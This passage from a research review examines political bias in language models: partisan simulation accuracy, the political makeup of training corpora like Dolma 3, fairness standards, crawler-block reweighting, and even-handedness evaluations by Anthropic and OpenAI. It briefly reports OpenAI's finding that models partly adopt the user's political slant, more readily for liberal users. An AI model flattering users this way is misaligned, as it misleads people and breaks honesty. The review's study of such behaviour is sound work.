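| GPT-3, prompted to write as a Democrat or Republican | 93% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets that mention the person or group | 93% |
| GPT-2 with continued training on the tweets | 97% |

The tweets greatly improved GPT-2. But GPT-3, a larger model, got 28 of the 30 right without them, about one fewer than the improved GPT-2. A simple search of the tweets did as well as GPT-3. The task was also fairly easy, since the list included Donald Trump, Barack Obama and both parties.

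To find committed partisans, Jiang and colleagues selected users who followed several politicians from one party and none from the other, so the study provides little evidence about people who break with their party. A model trained on these users' tweets could learn what separates the two parties without learning how much opinions vary within each.

Training on survey answers can help with that variation. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' answers and tested it on others. With interviews and surveys as input, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. Training also brought the spread of answers and the links between attitudes closer to those of real people. With only demographics as input, the trained model reached 62.2%, so examples from other people evidently don't replace information about the person whose answers are being predicted.

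The benefit of training on survey data may not carry over to new subjects. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a small model trained on survey data did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on familiar kinds of surveys. On new questions, about 4.7% of the small model's answers would have to change to match the distribution of real answers, compared with 3.3% of Claude's. Peng and colleagues also tested both a version of GPT-4.1 trained on their participants' earlier answers and a model built to predict human behavior, but neither beat ordinary GPT-4.1 overall.

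### How much of the error comes from missing text?

No study seems to have removed one political group's text from a pretraining corpus and measured how well the model predicted that group's survey answers. The existing evidence suggests that missing text explains at most part of why models represent some political groups less accurately than others.

Models make different errors about the same people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted too much opposition to vaccines among conservatives, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted none. This suggests that a shortage of conservative text isn't the main cause, since models trained largely on the web should then misjudge conservatives in similar ways. Commercial corpora may differ from each other more than open ones do, but post-training could also explain the contrast. Santurkar and colleagues suggest, for example, that OpenAI's models matched the views of people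 over 65 poorly partly because almost nobody of that age had rated answers for the company.

The models' own lean doesn't explain the errors well either. All the models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave answers on the Democratic side of the range of voters. But when Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 predict people's answers from demographics, its predictions leaned left by only 0.03 standard deviations. Most of its own lean evidently doesn't carry over into its predictions of other people's opinions.

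How uniform a group looks depends heavily on the prompt. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the same groups' opinions in two ways. When it answered 20 times as a member of a group, it often gave the same answer every time. When it estimated the percentages directly, the spread was close to the real one, and its estimate of the average was also better for 73% of the combinations of group and question. The model had learned that members of a group disagree, but its answers as individual members didn't reflect this. Bang and colleagues made simulated partisans less rigid by giving each one a level of interest in politics, personal values and a few stable disagreements with their party, then adjusting the totals to match survey results.

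Some errors would remain with any model, because a few demographic facts can't determine a person's opinions. A predictor that picks the most likely answer will also make people look too similar. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that in Mandarin-language surveys, a random forest, which is a standard statistical method, reduced the variety of answers more than language models did.

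Surveys are also imprecise. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested whether a model could rank questions by how much liberals and conservatives differed on them. The model's ranking had almost no correlation (0.08) with the ranking from real respondents. But the rankings from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of only 0.35, because liberals and conservatives gave similar answers to most of the questions.

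## What would fair representation require, and what can developers change?

No single standard of fairness suits every use of a language model. A model that simulates voters should match the public's opinions, while an assistant should be able to explain each side's case equally well and should present it fairly. Developers can balance a corpus by repeating or deleting political documents, but this adds nothing from communities that crawlers never reached. Post-training changes a model's answers more directly, but much of the evidence on how well it works comes from the developers.

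### Five standards applied to one court case

Standards of fairness can diverge widely. In the lethal-injection case *Baze v. Rees*, for example, 79% of the public agreed with the Supreme Court, but the documents in Dolma leaned slightly against the Court. The table shows what a corpus would need to meet each of five standards.

| Standard | Documents about lethal injection |
|---|---|
| Match the public's views | Almost four in favor for each one against |
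| Match what people publish | No change, so slightly more against |
| Favor reliable sources | Fewer false claims, whatever balance results |
| Give both sides equal space | Equal numbers for and against |
| Ask for equal competence and even-handed answers | Any mix from which the model can learn both cases well |

Matching the mix of political text to the public's views would stop prolific campaigners from counting for more than everyone else. But the public is sometimes wrong about facts, and a developer with users in many countries would have to decide which public to match. A movement supported by 0.5% of the population would also get only 0.5% of the political text, perhaps too little for a model to learn how its members think.

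Links, crawler blocks and filters have already shaped every open corpus, so leaving the published mix alone does not spare developers from making political judgments. A developer who changes nothing is accepting those earlier choices.

Conservative critics add that much published text already leans left. Rozado cites research showing that journalists and academics in Western countries lean left more often than right, and that Wikipedia's content leans somewhat left. Yet Rozado doubts that this explains the lean of base models, because these sources probably supply only a small part of their data. Wikipedia's share is small, but academic PDFs supply 14% of Dolma 3's tokens. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* instead attributes the lean to Reddit and Wikipedia. It describes Reddit as the largest source of training data, but Reddit supplied only about 3% of the tokens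 in the first Dolma corpus.

Other critics would favor reliable sources. The co-head of Free Press, writing in Pressing Issues, calls accurate information a public good and wants more money for public media, ethnic media and community newsrooms. A developer could apply the same idea by repeating pages from outlets with good factual ratings in the training data. This might make a model more accurate, but someone has to rate the outlets.

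Wikipedia's ratings of news sources are contentious. The Daily Wire complains that editors class CNN, The New York Times and the BBC as generally reliable, and Fox News, Newsmax and The Federalist as generally unreliable. Hot Air's *Political Bias at Wikipedia and in AI* (2025) argues that Wikipedia therefore repeats left-leaning news sites and shuts out papers such as the New York Post. It concedes that Wikipedia warns editors about bias in two left-leaning magazines, The Nation and Mother Jones. The Georgetown researcher DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, replies that people who believe vaccines cause autism will naturally see relying on credible institutions as a problem.

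DiResta's reply is a good defense against false claims, but it answers only part of the complaint. Yang and Colavizza found that factual reliability didn't explain the liberal lean of Wikipedia's citations, so something other than accuracy must contribute. Rating each article would be fairer than rating whole outlets, but the quality classifier that Gururangan and colleagues tested couldn't distinguish reliable news from unreliable news.

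Equal space is the easiest standard to check, and it favors neither of the two main American parties. Its main weakness is false equivalence. According to PSG Consulting, critics fear that rewarding even-handedness could lead a model to present vaccine science and anti-vaccine claims in equal depth. A corpus balanced by equal space could have the same problem.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* asks developers to document what is in their data and explicitly does not call for equal balance. Ceron and colleagues argue that giving every opinion an equal chance could violate human rights, for example by making room for defenses of Nazism. A developer could exclude such views by balancing only mainstream positions, but would still have to decide how to treat libertarians, populists and centrists, who don't belong to either the left or the right.

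The last standard applies to the model's answers and allows the training data to be uneven. Rozado proposes a version in which AI systems are accurate about facts and take no side on lawful questions of value that divide people along party lines. An assistant could say that vaccines don't cause autism and still present both sides of the argument over whether schools should require them. This removes much of the risk of false equivalence, although people also disagree about which questions are factual. It seems the best standard for an assistant, provided that developers also test competence, because a model can be equally polite to both sides while describing one badly.

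### Balancing the political documents in Dolma 3

Ceron and colleagues classify 3.84% of Dolma 3's documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. The table shows three ways to make the two groups equal and the average number of copies of each document in each case.

| Method | Copies of left-leaning documents | Copies of right-leaning documents | Political share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
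| No change | 1 | 1 | 6.0% |
| Repeat right-leaning documents | 1 | 1.77 | 7.6% |
| Delete left-leaning documents | 0.57 | 1 | 4.4% |
| Do some of each | 0.78 | 1.38 | 6.0% |

The political share in the second row takes into account that the copies also make the corpus larger:

(3.84 + 3.84) / (100 + 3.84 − 2.17) ≈ 7.6%

For all of Dolma 3's web documents, the second row means adding about 53 million copies, and the third means deleting about 53 million documents.

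An average of 1.77 copies is modest, since Dolma 3 already includes some pages seven times. But the two kinds of repetition multiply, so a right-leaning page that already appears seven times would appear about 12 times. The model might then memorize the page's wording, and the extra copies would add no new arguments. Deleting left-leaning documents instead avoids this problem, but the model loses examples of how people on the left think and write.

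Errors in the labels would also leave the corpus unbalanced. If the classifier makes the same errors on Dolma 3 as on news articles, the sample really contains about 25,600 left-leaning and 10,900 right-leaning documents, and only about 8,200 of the right-leaning ones are labeled correctly. Repeating everything labeled right-leaning 1.77 times raises the number of documents that really lean right to about 17,300, so the corpus still has 1.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The developer would also have repeated some 2,100 documents that don't lean right.

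Even with perfect labels, equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents wouldn't balance the data on each policy. In RefinedWeb, right-leaning documents would have to appear 2.27 times on average to match the number of left-leaning ones. The table applies that multiplier to two policies, assuming that every document against environmental protection or in favor of immigration limits is right-leaning.

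| Policy | For / against now | For / against after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 / 217 | 839 / 493 |
| Limits on immigration | 234 / 280 | 531 / 280 |

Supporters of environmental protection would still be well ahead. On immigration, the side that favors limits would go from a nearly even split to a lead of almost two to one. A developer could balance each policy separately, but that would require stance labels for millions of documents.

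Repetition also adds copies of false stories along with careful essays. A developer could repeat only reliable right-leaning documents, but would then need a reliability rating that conservatives accept. Repetition also can't represent private Facebook groups or podcasts without transcripts, because the corpus contains nothing from them.

Balancing Olmo 3's post-training data would be much easier. In the sample of example answers, deleting 2,766 of the 144,927 documents would make left and right equal. Many of those documents may be refusals of offensive requests, so a developer should read some of them before deleting any.

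### Making up for sites that block crawlers

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers measure which kinds of sites allow crawling, then adjust their sampling to keep the corpus representative. They don't give a formula. The simplest one would weight each group of outlets by

w = 1 / (1 − b)

where b is the share of the group that blocks the crawler. With their figures for GPTBot, text from neutral outlets would get a weight of 2.4, left-leaning outlets 1.2 and right-leaning outlets 1.04. This would help restore the political center, which a simple balance of left and right ignores.

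Popular sites block crawlers more often, which violates the method's assumption that outlets that allow crawling resemble those that block it. Small sites would therefore stand in for national newspapers. PSG Consulting reports that the median center-left outlet blocks all seven of the most important AI crawlers, which leaves few comparable outlets to give extra weight. The weights would work better if developers calculated them separately for large and small outlets, as long as some large ones still allow crawling.

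A developer who relies on the usual quality scores may not notice a decline in highly factual news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's tokens scoring high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, while the share from highly factual news outlets fell by about two fifths between 2020 and 2025.

Companies that can afford licenses can use them to restore the missing articles to their training data. Makers of open corpora don't benefit, because they can't redistribute text that a publisher has licensed to one company.

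### Private groups and the problem of consent

Developers could ask closed communities to share their text, which would fill a gap that neither reweighting existing data nor licensing newspapers can. Consent is difficult, though, because the administrator of a political WhatsApp group can't consent for its 200 members, and a member who agrees to share a conversation is also sharing what other people wrote. Removing names offers limited protection, because a message about a local dispute or a family illness can identify its author. A model may also be able to infer members' politics from posts on other subjects. People who could lose a job or a visa over their views have the most reason to refuse, so even a careful project would miss some of the communities most important to include.

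Private messages can also reach a developer without the participants' agreement. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data with a $10 million bid. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that the data included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Google promised that personally identifying information would be removed before the transfer, but the flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, and the sale was not final when the paper was written. A failed political platform could sell its archive in much the same way. That would add a missing community to one company's training data, but the community's members would have had no say, and outside researchers would probably have no access to the data.

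Paying people for interviews avoids most of these problems. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, together with surveys, made a model's predictions considerably more accurate. At a typical 150 words a minute, those interviews come to about 19 million words. That would be negligible in pretraining data, but Rozado shifted GPT-3.5 to the left or right with only about 7 million tokens. Interviews with members of closed groups could therefore be useful for post-training, and even more useful for testing whether a model describes those groups correctly.

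### Grok, Arya and Truth Search

Some conservative platforms have released their own chatbots. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, including Arya, from the social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Truth Social. It asked each question three times and used the most common answer.

Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question and placed furthest right on both quizzes. Its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions, and it often garbled the options, producing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer.

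Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets, and the articles often had little to do with the question. Yet its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity's technology. Changing the sources a chatbot cites evidently doesn't by itself change the positions it takes.

Correcting a model once, or even several times, doesn't necessarily make its answers politically consistent. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation. Elon Musk apologized for the answer, and the next day a new version of Grok named low birth rates instead. Brookings found that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

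These chatbots give users a choice, and a platform's owner can train on posts that other developers can't get. But a conservative score on a quiz doesn't show that Arya understands Gab's users, who disagree with one another on many issues. A better test would compare how accurately Arya and a general-purpose model predict those users' opinions or explain their posts. Apparently nobody has published such a test. Rozado also warns that people may choose whichever model confirms what they already believe, although if every model leaned the same way, people's views could become more uniform.

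### Training and testing for even-handed answers

Developers of general-purpose assistants have instead tried to make one model treat all sides fairly. Anthropic rewards Claude during post-training for answers that reflect chosen values and traits. It then adds instructions on neutrality to the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), the instructions are to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terminology, and pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that the people who hold it would accept the description.

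Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same task from opposite sides. One example in eWeek's *Anthropic* asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with these results:

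| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Llama 4 came last, although Meta had said it gave strongly slanted answers half as often as its predecessor. Both results could be correct, because a model that rarely takes sides can still write a much better essay for one side than for the other. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, about the same as the year before.

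In Anthropic's test of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models graded. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts, and the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't complete the task in the prompt. The two graders therefore applied somewhat different standards of fairness. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). It has published its method and prompts, so others can rerun the test with a different grader.

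OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. Each of its 100 topics has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
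- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Bias was about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, the most biased of which scored 0.138. Angry liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than angry conservative ones did. This suggests that a model's apparent lean comes partly from going along with the user, and that models do this more readily with liberal users.

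OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. For example, if one response in 1,000 were political (a hypothetical figure), 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. Brookings criticizes OpenAI for giving outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

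The Decoder raises a different objection, that training Claude to acknowledge "traditional values and institutions" brings it into line with the Trump administration's demands. The timing doesn't fully support this, because Anthropic had been reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025, five months before the administration's order on "woke AI". The order may well have encouraged the later work, though.

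Neither company's test involves asking people from each side whether a model has described their views correctly. Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users to judge whether models were slanted, in a study summarized by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. Trust is an imperfect measure, because people tend to prefer models that agree with them. But if Republicans and Democrats both accepted a model's account of their own views, that would be good evidence that the account was accurate.

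OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, which now shapes many answers about current politics. Klonick and DiResta write that Reddit's share of the sources ChatGPT cites fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within days in August 2026, without public explanation. A developer could balance the training data, pass every test of even-handedness and then change the political mix of its search sources within days. The tests would have to include web search, and developers would have to repeat them whenever the search system changed.

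### Neutrality orders and disclosure rules

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026 and to write both principles into their contracts. The order applies only to government purchases, but a developer may not want to maintain a separate version of a model for the public.

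Brookings objects that the order treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, so a model could fail the neutrality requirement by explaining a concept that many scholars use. Brookings tested the chatbots in 2025 and found no sign that any mainstream one except Grok had moved to the right in response to politics in Washington.

The conservative America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* opposes letting the government decide where companies "set the ideological dial". It proposes that Congress require the largest developers to publish the values they train for, how they test for bias, and the results. Users could then choose between models. Ceron and colleagues, who start from quite different concerns, also recommend that developers disclose what their training data contains. Disclosure is easier to agree on than balance because it doesn't require a shared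 definition of fairness.

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The rule has applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies must name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of the domains their own crawlers copied, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

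Such a list could reveal a lot. C4 has 15.7 million domains, so its top 10% would include about 1.6 million, among them Breitbart and Stormfront. But a list of domains doesn't show how many pages the filters removed from each site or how often the developer repeated the remaining pages. A developer could list both a left-wing and a right-wing forum despite having kept almost nothing from either. To check, outsiders would need token counts for each large domain before and after filtering, which the template doesn't request.
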